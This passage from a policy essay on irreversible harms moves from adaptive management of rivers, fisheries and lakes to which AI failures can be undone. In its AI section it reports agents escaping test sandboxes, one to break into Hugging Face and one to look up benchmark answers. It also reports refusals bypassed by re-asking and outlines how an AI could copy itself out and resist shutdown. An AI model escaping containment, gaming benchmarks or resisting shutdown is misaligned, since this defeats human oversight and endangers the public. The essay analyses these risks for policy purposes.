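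The numbers in Gan's scenario come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without safety research, the risk from running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would need about 17 months to bring it down to the ceiling, even if they used all their computing power for safety. The deadline allows a year's delay, for a total of 30 months. If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

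One rule puts all computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The rule works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

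The scenario's starting risk is high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Lowering the starting risk and the ceiling in proportion leaves the productivity requirements unchanged, so the main unknown is still how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. A pause also doesn't reduce the risk from models already in use unless the time goes into making them safer.

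### When delay is irreversible too

Irreversibility can also count against caution, because Frazier's point that a bad rule can do lasting damage applies to delay as well. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment gains nothing from its later approval. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, as when a fishing company has bought boats it can't use for anything else. Gans cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that holding up technology forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". Gan's model has a deadline because a developer that pauses for too long may lose its lead for good.

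The example can include such losses. Suppose the harm persists, and waiting one period permanently reduces the later gain from a safe technology from 10 to *g*. Waiting for research is then worth 0.8*g*, while allowing the technology now is still worth 4. Allowing it now is therefore better only if *g* is below 5, meaning that the delay destroys more than half the later gain. If the harm stops on withdrawal, allowing it now was already better, and any lasting loss from delay adds to that advantage.

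Quasi-option value belongs to whichever choice keeps more of the valuable options open, which may not be the stricter rule. A temporary hold on one dangerous use may preserve nearly all of those options, while a ban that disperses a research field for a generation may not. The case for waiting is weakest when a rival will release the same technology anyway. If the harm would cross the border, a government that waits gives up the benefits without protecting its people.

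## What is the record of adaptive management near irreversible ecological thresholds?

Managers of rivers, forests and fisheries can rarely wait for research to settle a question. Even where waiting has a quasi-option value, someone has to set this year's catch limit or decide how much water to release from a dam. Adaptive management means treating each of these decisions as a test, monitoring the result and revising the next decision. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it in the 1970s. As Rist recounts in *Adaptive management*, they did so partly out of frustration with attempts to predict ecosystems by modelling. Holling set out the method in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Walters concluded in *Adaptive management of renewable resources* (1986) that "deliberately experimental policies" should be a basic part of resource management.

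In adaptive management, scientists first model how they think the system works, preferably in several rival versions, and work out what each version predicts a given action will do. Managers then act, scientists monitor what happens, and the version that predicted best gets more weight in the next decision. In trial and error, by contrast, a manager tries something and keeps it if nothing seems to go wrong. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) adds that managers should first agree on goals with the people affected and have more than one option, which can include doing nothing. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) says the approach allows strong inference, but warns that managers may not learn to predict or control the system in time.

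Passive managers choose the action they expect to do the most good and learn from whatever follows, while active managers choose partly for what the action will teach them. Suppose a salmon river has given a steady catch for twenty years, and two models fit the record equally well. In one, the river can't support a larger run, while in the other, the run would double if the fleet left more fish to spawn. A passive manager who trusts the first model keeps the catch the same, so both models continue to fit and she never finds out which is right. An active manager cuts the catch for a few years and watches the run. This costs the fleet some income, and isn't worth doing if the answer would hardly change the policy. She could also learn by fishing harder, but that might destroy the run.

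### How often managers have done it

Walters (2007), in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most failed in the sense that nobody ever ran an experiment. The few that included one had serious trouble with monitoring. He attributed these problems to insufficient monitoring funds, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of running a new programme.

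Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature up to October 2011 and found 1,336 relevant articles. Only 61 claimed to describe adaptive management in practice, and these covered 54 projects. Half of the projects reported quantitative results, and 13 compared their results with an underlying model. Only four of those 13 had lasted more than ten years. No fisheries project in the review claimed to practise adaptive management. The true number of adaptive management projects is probably higher, because the counts leave out projects that nobody wrote up and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting.

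The best-known success of adaptive management is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. Johnson and Pine report in *Governing for Learning* that regulators have used competing models of the duck population to set each year's hunting rules since 1995, and update their confidence in each model as results come in. Johnson and Pine argue that adaptive management needs a decision that recurs, uncertainty that evidence can reduce, and a manager with real control over the outcome. Duck hunting meets these conditions. A decision that might push an ecosystem past a point of no return doesn't meet the first, because after a bad result there is no comparable decision left to improve.

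### Agencies in court

By 2010 American agencies were using the term "adaptive management" so freely that *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2011) called it "the tonic of natural resources policy". A follow-up, *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016), examined the federal court opinions on adaptive management published up to the start of 2015. Judges most often faulted plans for having vague objectives and procedures, no thresholds to monitor, or no stated action to take if monitoring showed that a threshold had been crossed. Fischman and Ruhl call this "AM-lite", in which an agency keeps the freedom to change its plans without committing to learn anything.

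In 2007, a federal court rejected an agency's plan for the delta smelt, a small fish threatened by California's water pumps. Under the plan, bad survey results would prompt a group of experts to meet and consider what to do, but nobody then had to do anything. Fischman and Ruhl's findings come from lawsuits, which are a skewed sample because opponents don't sue over every plan, so they show how plans go wrong better than how often. They also found a conflict that better drafting can't remove. Under administrative law, agencies are expected to reach final decisions that the public can challenge, while adaptive management keeps decisions open.

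In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011), the law professor Holly Doremus questioned whether agencies should adopt adaptive management so readily. She argued that learning takes money and time, and that an agency should first check that it lacks information it needs, that it can expect to learn soon enough to matter, and that it will still be able to adjust. The last two conditions may not hold near an irreversible threshold.

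Eric Biber, also a law professor, explains in *The Problem of Environmental Monitoring* (2011) that agencies neglect monitoring because it is dull, takes decades, and may produce results that embarrass the agency paying for it. He suggests giving the job to separate agencies. California's marine reserves fit his account. The law behind them requires an adaptive approach, but Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, found plenty of public involvement in siting the reserves and little commitment to finding out whether they work.

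### Artificial floods at Glen Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam has held back the Colorado River's sand since 1963, and the Grand Canyon downstream now gets less than 5 percent of its former supply. Without new sand, the river wears away the sandbars that provide beaches, campsites and sheltered water for fish. The dam's operators have tried to rebuild the sandbars with artificial floods, which lift sand off the riverbed and leave it higher up the banks. In November 2016, they planned a four-day release peaking at 36,000 cubic feet per second, two to six times the normal flow (KJZZ, *Experimental High Flows Begin At Glen Canyon Dam*, 2016).

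With only one such dam on one such river, scientists can't compare flooded canyons with unflooded ones, but they have learned a good deal by testing competing models against what each flood does. Topping, Grams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*, recount that the first flood, in 1996, followed a year of little new sand and fairly high dam releases. It built some bars by using up sand already in the river, and two bars where the bed was coarse lost about 90 percent of their higher sand. Measurements also showed that moderate flows washed away sand from tributaries, which planners had assumed would build up over the years. Scientists therefore proposed timing floods to follow large inflows of sand from the Paria River, a tributary below the dam. A flood in 2004 supported the idea but suggested that no single flood could restore every bar.

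From 2012, a protocol called for a flood after each large delivery of sand. Operators released floods after four of the first five such deliveries, and between 2012 and 2016 the floods generally added more sand to the bars than ordinary dam operations removed. From 2017 to 2025 they released floods after only two of five, and the bars generally lost more sand than they gained. The two periods also differed in other ways, including how much water the dam released between floods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the floods. But Topping and colleagues also found that during floods, bars grew at about 60 percent of sites and shrank at only about 10 percent. They concluded that the missing floods had hampered both learning and sandbar building.

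Topping and colleagues expected the sand supply to justify another flood in spring 2026. By September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that conditions had met the scientific thresholds for releases but the administration had decided against them. Officials also refused to release cool water to protect a threatened native fish, which would have strained hydropower, according to the Associated Press' *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (2026). The Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which runs the dam, had made such releases in 2024 and 2025 to stop smallmouth bass, an invasive predator, from spawning. A separate agency monitors Glen Canyon, much as Biber recommends. It could show that operators were skipping floods, but it had no power to order the releases.

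Glen Canyon is about as forgiving a place to experiment as a large river offers, because managers can run a skipped flood in another year. But the canyon has lost more than 28 million metric tons of sand since 1963. It lost about 12 million of those tons in the late 1990s, mostly during long periods of high releases, and the river has not fully replaced them. Between 30 and 50 percent of the sand in the sandbars dates from before the dam. Managers can repeat each test, but they are using sand that the river may never fully replace.

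### The northern cod

Managers of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador had no second chance for a generation. After Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 miles in 1977, government scientists expected the stock to rebuild, and for years their estimates suggested it was. The estimates relied heavily on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high while the stock fell because the remaining cod crowded together and crews got better at finding them. By the mid-1980s, inshore fishermen, whose gear caught the cod that came to the coast, were complaining of poor catches.

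In 1989 the scientists concluded that they had badly overestimated the northern cod stock, and their advice pointed to a catch limit of about 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, facing the loss of jobs in hundreds of coastal communities, set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, down from 266,000 the year before. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, at first for two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), and the moratorium did not fully end until 2024.

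Nobody practised adaptive management in the strict sense, so it would be unfair to count the collapse as a failure of the method. Managers revised the quota as estimates came in, but they did not set up rival models, choose catches that would test those models against each other or commit in advance to a response. A model built on the inshore catches would have made quite different predictions from the official one, and the disagreement might have shown up years earlier. In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (1996), Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire warned against using commercial catch rates to track abundance and called for continued investment in research surveys. Better estimates might still not have saved the cod, because the minister allowed nearly double the catch that his scientists' advice implied.

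Northern cod have recovered substantially, though the extent is disputed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) puts the weight of spawning fish at 2.3 times the limit reference point, the level below which it treats a stock as critically depleted. It estimates a 70 percent probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone", for the first time since the moratorium. VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased* (2026) reported a 55 percent rise in quotas, raising the commercial limit to 59,000 tonnes. That is less than a quarter of the 1988 limit.

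The campaign group Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* that the new label mostly reflects a lowered limit reference point and an upward revision of the biomass estimate, and that there are not meaningfully more cod in the sea. The yearly figures can't rule this out, because their 95 percent intervals overlap. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the ratio at 2.0, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.3, and the 2026 interval was 1.4 to 3.7. But the same assessment found that the department's model tends to underestimate the spawning stock, which is a safer error than the one the department made in the 1980s.

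Neighbouring stocks have done much worse. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada put them at 30 percent of their limit in 2025. The department also reports that cod south of Newfoundland have been in the critical zone since 2000. The northern cod's return is therefore weak evidence of how long another collapsed stock would take to recover, or whether it would recover at all.

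### Why small steps can mislead

A cautious manager might raise the pressure on an ecosystem a little at a time and stop at the first sign of trouble. A lake shows why that can fail. In a simplified version of the model in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999), the phosphorus in the water, *x*, changes at the rate

*a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

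Here *a* is the inflow of phosphorus from farms and sewage, and *b* is the rate at which the lake loses it. The last term is the phosphorus that lake-bed mud releases back into the water. This release is negligible in a clear lake and rises steeply as the lake gets dirtier.

When *b* is 0.52 and the inflow rises from 0.05 to 0.07, phosphorus settles at about 0.24 instead of 0.13, and the lake stays fairly clear. Just above an inflow of 0.0735, the clear state disappears and phosphorus released from the mud drives the total up to about 1.4. Ecologists call this jump a regime shift. If the manager then cuts the inflow back to 0.07, which was safe before, the lake stays murky. It clears only when the inflow drops below about 0.02, roughly a quarter of the level at which it tipped. This gap between the tipping and recovery levels is hysteresis. If *b* is below 0.5, a lake that has tipped never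 clears, even if the inflow stops altogether.

The cod's slow return looks like hysteresis. When adult cod are scarce, the smaller fish they used to eat can prey on young cod or compete with them for food, which holds the stock down. But the cod could have recovered slowly without any threshold, because the water was unusually cold in the early 1990s, the capelin that cod feed on became scarce, and some fishing continued.

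Thresholds may also be less common than the theory suggests. In *Thresholds for Ecological Responses to Global Change Do Not Emerge from Empirical Data* (2020), Hillebrand and colleagues reviewed 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured impacts and rarely detected a threshold. Mostly the damage grew and became more variable as the pressure increased. But short or small experiments could easily miss a threshold, and if people wrongly assume there is none, the first to cross it suffer the harm.

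### Acting before the shift

Whether a manager who fears a regime shift should be more careful depends on what she can influence. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) compares a shift that wipes out the stock with one that only slows its growth, and a risk the manager can't affect with one she can.

Suppose a fish stock of *s* thousand tonnes grows by 0.2*s*(1 − *s*/100) thousand tonnes a year, and its manager discounts the future at 4 percent. With no threat to the stock, she should hold it at 40 thousand tonnes, where leaving one more tonne in the sea adds 0.04 tonnes to annual growth, a return equal to her discount rate. If there is a 6 percent chance each year that the whole stock vanishes, whatever she does, fish left in the sea are a worse investment, and she should reduce the stock to 25 thousand tonnes. If the threat is instead an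 ecological shift that would slow growth but leave the existing fish, and she still can't affect its probability, she should keep the stock at 40 thousand tonnes.

A fishery manager should be more cautious when a larger fish stock makes a shift to slower growth less likely. If each extra thousand tonnes cuts the yearly risk of that shift by a tenth of a percentage point, and the shift would be as bad for her as losing 40 thousand tonnes, she should hold the stock at 50 thousand tonnes. When her fishing affects the risk of losing the whole stock, she has a reason to catch more before it collapses and a reason to catch less to make collapse less likely, so the best choice depends on the size of each effect. A manager who wrongly believes that she can't affect the risk of collapse will therefore fish harder when she ought to ease off.

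A manager would be better placed if she could see a shift coming. Near a threshold, an ecosystem recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its fluctuations should grow larger and last longer. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) proposed watching for these changes. Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They added a top predator over three years while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison, and saw warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

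In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), Pace and colleagues fertilised two lakes, left a third alone, and stopped fertilising one of the two when its warning indicators passed limits they had set beforehand. That lake soon resembled the untouched one, while the other fertilised lake had a large algal bloom. This is active adaptive management at its best, with frequent measurements, a rule for when to stop, and lakes where damage was acceptable.

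Warning signals are less reliable outside such experiments. Hastings and Wysham, in *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (2010), found models in which the usual indicators never rise before the shift. Boettiger and Hastings, in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold and selected those that collapsed by chance. Many of these also appeared to show warning signals, so finding a signal in the records of ecosystems that collapsed is weak evidence that the signal can predict collapse.

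A correct warning can also come too late. *Turning Back from the Brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) modeled a lake fishery in which heavy fishing or shoreline building could cause an ecological shift. The indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun. Managers could still stop it if fishing was the cause, because they could cut fishing at once. Restoring a built-up shoreline takes years, so they had to start that work well before the indicators gave a clear warning.

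## Which AI failures cannot be undone?

Pace and colleagues saved one of their lakes because they could stop adding fertiliser, the lake recovered once they did, and frequent measurements showed them when to act. AI failures can be sorted by the same three conditions: whether people can stop the harm, whether they can repair the damage already done, and whether anyone would notice in time. A failure may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a hospital can quickly switch off a faulty diagnostic model, but that does not help patients who have already died.

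### Permanent loss and costly repair

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is permanent in a trivial sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. For larger losses, he suggests asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state. People can restore a lost forest, though sometimes at a prohibitive price, but they can't bring back 200 people who died from air pollution.

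A permanent harm, such as losing a wisdom tooth, doesn't justify much caution unless it is also serious. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein therefore separates two principles. One applies the reasoning behind quasi-option value to irreversible harms, and the other calls for special precautions when the worst case is a catastrophe. A week without electronic payments might be a catastrophe from which a country fully recovers, while a leaked medical record is a small but permanent harm.

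Sunstein also distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". Economists mean that someone has committed money or land and can't get it back. Environmentalists often mean that something unique, such as a species, is gone and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. A regulator who uses the second meaning can't treat compensation as repair, but still has to work out how much to spend on prevention. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds the case in which outsiders can never know whether a remedy was enough.

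### Failures that someone can switch off or patch

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users only send it requests. If it gives dangerous advice, the developer can restore an earlier version or shut it off for everyone at once. Failures of hosted models are therefore the easiest to recover from, provided the developer is willing to act.

Even a serious AI failure can be recoverable at this stage. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, agents that OpenAI was testing in mid-2026 escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI later described a two-week pause in training and tighter security controls. But switching a model off doesn't undo what it did while running. For example, nobody can restore the secrecy of information an intruder has already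 read.

AI models can find vulnerabilities in software and write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a vulnerability to take over a machine. Once the software's makers issue a patch, any machine that installs it is safe from that exploit. Full recovery is harder because some owners never install patches, some old software has nobody left to maintain it, and a patch cannot undo the theft of data.

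The threat of AI hacking is real but easy to overstate. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testing bodies, reports that the Chinese model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack, but the network had no active defenders. The best reason for optimism is that defenders can use AI too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of the company's hacking-capable models to find and fix flaws.

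### Publishing a model's weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted product on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. It then put the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, and anyone could download them.

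A download is a complete copy of the model that runs without contacting Moonshot, so deleting the original would not affect it, and its owner can pass it on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer also loses monitoring, request filters and bans on abusive users, because these all require control over access to the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often train the refusals away. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

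Supporters of open weights accept this but dispute how much harm follows. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Moonshot tried to reduce the harm before release. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had found the model got steadily better at hacking as training continued. It traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a hint and three attempts to make the target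 run code of the attacker's choice.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 percent of these tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removal and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. The removal therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. That is little protection against an attacker who can move on to another target after a failure. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could also try to train the missing skill back in.

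Kimi K3 shows how much later training can change a model. In July, it failed to exploit any of the 41 flaws that UK AISI and CAISI gave it to run arbitrary code, while the most capable models averaged 20. Those results made the alarm about open models look exaggerated, but K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training. A regulator who approved the release of K3's weights based on the July tests could have badly misjudged what others might make of the model, even though the tests were right about K3 as it stood. Few people who download a model could match Moonshot's computing power and expertise, but a rival company or a government might.

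The harm from a release also depends on how far the model lags behind closed ones, whose weights stay private. In July AISI put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general benchmarks.

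During the lag, defenders can use the closed models to find flaws before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. If defenders fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 41 percent are still vulnerable after four months and 21 percent after seven, so shortening the lag from seven months to four roughly doubles the number exposed. The lag helps much less with harms that a few months of preparation can't reduce.

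According to Maier, Moonshot's stated rule is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's later tests fit that claim. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. The rule's weakness is that it would allow the release of any capability, however dangerous, a few months after a closed developer offered it with monitoring and bans in place. AISI found that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held while openly available models had become better at hacking.

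### What openness is worth

For most models, the case for publishing weights is strong. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model privately and adapt it to their own work, and that safety researchers can study it in ways they can't study a closed one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to fit on the handset. Permanence is part of the benefit, since a provider can't change or withdraw a model that others have built on. Anthropic, which critics accused of wanting to ban open models, calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

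Supporters also argue that openness improves security. The version of the industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that closed models can be breached. Moonshot adds that open models can help people audit old code that rarely gets a security review. A release may also add little to an existing danger. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same exploit test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have denied attackers that level of skill.

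That last argument is the best reason to think a release is recoverable in practice. Nobody can recall the copies, but the extra damage may be small if similar models are already available and defenders keep patching. The argument is weaker for the first open model to gain a new dangerous ability. In that case, delaying the release lets the developer decide later whether to go ahead. Developers sometimes do delay, as Z.ai did when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Sunstein warns that delay can also bring irreversible losses.

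### Stolen weights and dangerous knowledge

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft. If the model is unreleased, defenders also lose the months that a lag would have given them to prepare, and the public gets none of the benefits of openness. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

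A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block many of the relevant answers. Someone who stole the model's weights would not face those filters.

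Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer has little more control over the copy than over published weights. The best hope is that the thief may keep the model secret, which limits how many people can misuse it, and that newer models will eventually surpass it. Large models are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and mainly organisations with a lot of hardware can run them. Copying that much data takes a little over three hours at a gigabit per second, but more than four months at a megabit per second. A strict limit on outgoing data could therefore give staff time to catch a theft in progress.

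Dangerous knowledge is even harder to contain, because people remember it and can write it down. Withdrawing a model that supplied a method for making a pathogen doesn't remove the method. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting experiments. Kolt, a law professor, had earlier cited the danger that chemists' drug-discovery tools could be used to design chemical weapons.

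An attacker who knows how to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a government can restrict materials after the knowledge has spread. This is a good reason to think that many leaks of knowledge will not cause a disaster. The reason is weaker if the attacker has help with troubleshooting, because an inexperienced attacker would otherwise get stuck when experiments fail.

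### Dependence

People can become dependent on AI even if no system malfunctions. A tax office that automates its casework may let experienced staff go, scrap its old software and stop training replacements. Each step makes it more expensive to switch back. Similarly, some sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's model could not stop using a harmful technology. This kind of dependence is closest to Sunstein's economic meaning of irreversibility, in which people lose an earlier option because they have spent the money elsewhere.

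So far the evidence is mostly about single organisations. The industry letter describes lock-in to one provider as a common worry among businesses, which is a much weaker claim than that a society can't do without AI. There are good reasons to expect recovery, since people can relearn skills and rebuild offices, and open weights let a firm keep using a model after its provider stops supporting it. The difficulty is noticing the problem in time. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable groups through long use of AI models, with no obvious moment to step in.

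### Mass deaths and loss of control

No one can undo the deaths in a mass killing, but whether people can stop the harm from growing depends on the weapon. A chemical attack ends when the chemical disperses, while a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the attackers have been caught. The evidence that AI could contribute to such attacks comes mainly from tests like AISI's, which measure models' knowledge and capabilities rather than how often anyone would succeed in an attack.

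A society can recover from losses that are permanent for the victims. Countries have survived wars and pandemics with their governments intact and most of their options still open, and California could still change its laws the day after many events that exceed its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The ability to recover distinguishes these events from human extinction, but it is a poor reason to wait for a disaster and learn from it. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for extra precautions partly because people may underestimate very large losses and because politicians delay measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later.

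Lasting loss of human control over AI would be the hardest failure to undo, because people would lose the means of correcting other failures. An AI system might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, obtain money or human helpers, and resist attempts to shut it down. If it succeeded for long enough, people could be unable to fix the problem even if they knew what had gone wrong.

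No AI model has escaped, stayed free and kept power, but some have escaped. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Neither episode shows that a model could stay free or would try to keep power. People detected both escapes, but any that went undetected would not be on record.

The strongest argument that people could recover is that large models need a great deal of specialised hardware, and people can cut off its power. The argument is most convincing for a single model in a known data centre and least convincing for many copies on rented machines whose owners don't know what they are running. Mengesha also describes a case in which a model copies itself out but fails to improve itself, so officials can't tell how dangerous the situation is. He argues that nuclear and public-health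 authorities learned by doing over decades, but that institutions can't safely do this when harms are severe and there is little time to respond.

The table gives the most likely answers for each failure. The order is approximate, since a small theft may do less harm than a badly faulty hosted model.

| Failure | Can people stop the harm? | Can they repair its effects? | Would anyone notice in time? |
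|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hosted model | Yes, by switching it off | Mostly, but not deaths or exposed secrets | Usually |
| Software vulnerability | Yes, on machines that get the patch | Mostly, but stolen data stays stolen | Often, if defenders look first |
| Public release of weights | No recall; defenders can protect some targets | Depends on the misuse | The release, yes; private misuse, often not |
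| Theft of weights | Only by recovering every copy | Depends on the misuse | Possibly not |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | Only by blocking its use | The knowledge can't be withdrawn | Often not before someone uses it |
| Social or economic dependence | Yes, but slowly and at rising cost | Largely, over years | Probably late |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Sometimes; hardest with a contagious pathogen | Not for the dead; society may recover | The attack, yes; the preparations, perhaps not |
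| Lasting loss of human control | No, once it is lasting | Not by human choice | Perhaps, while control is only partly lost |

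## Can the effects of one jurisdiction's mistake stay within its borders?

The harm from a bad AI tutor stays mostly in the classrooms of the school district that bought it. But if a thief copies a model's weights from a company in one country, people everywhere else face the risks from the copy, however careful their own governments have been. How well one government's precautions protect its people depends on how they combine with other governments' precautions.

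### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had traditionally assumed that separate efforts to provide something everyone shares simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared that assumption with two others. Let *x*ᵢ be the effort of jurisdiction *i*, and *X* the protection that everyone ends up with:

- Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
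- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to global threats in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals add up, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines everyone's protection. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because everyone's outcome depends on the most successful participant. Researchers in the United States developed both main polio vaccines for Americans, and the whole world uses them.

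The temptation to free-ride also differs between the rules. Suppose five towns each maintain a stretch of one sea wall. A town that neglects its stretch floods along with the rest, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. If the towns were instead looking for a cure for a disease, each could wait for another to find it. Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision should be milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with people who made their choices in turn, and the results strongly supported it under all three rules.

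Even good incentives may not be enough. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet Barrett describes a campaign that had barely enough money, needed a good deal of political luck, and nearly failed.

### Five jurisdictions

Suppose five jurisdictions each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious lapse. If each lapse harms only the place where it happens, each jurisdiction faces a 10 percent chance of harm. If a single lapse harms everybody, each faces a 41 percent chance, because the chance that all five avoid a lapse is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If harm occurs only when all five fail, for example because a defence found by any one of them would protect everybody, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

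When one lapse harms everybody, a jurisdiction that eliminated its own risk would still face a 34 percent chance of harm. If it halved its risk to 5 percent, the chance for everyone would fall from 41 to about 38 percent, and four-fifths of the benefit would go to the others. This differs a little from Hirshleifer's strict minimum, where extra effort by anyone but the least careful achieves nothing. Here extra care by any jurisdiction lowers the overall risk, and lowers it more when the others are careful. Halving one jurisdiction's risk lowers the overall chance of harm by 3.3 percentage points if the other four are at 10 percent, and by 4.8 points if they are at 1 percent.

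The calculation also depends on independence, since governments that copied the same mistaken rule could all fail together.

### Where AI fits

Preventing the release of a dangerous model resembles a weakest-link problem. If four governments require strong security and a fifth lets a developer post the weights of an equivalent model online, people in all five jurisdictions can download them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) therefore suggests that managing global risks may require effective regulation worldwide.

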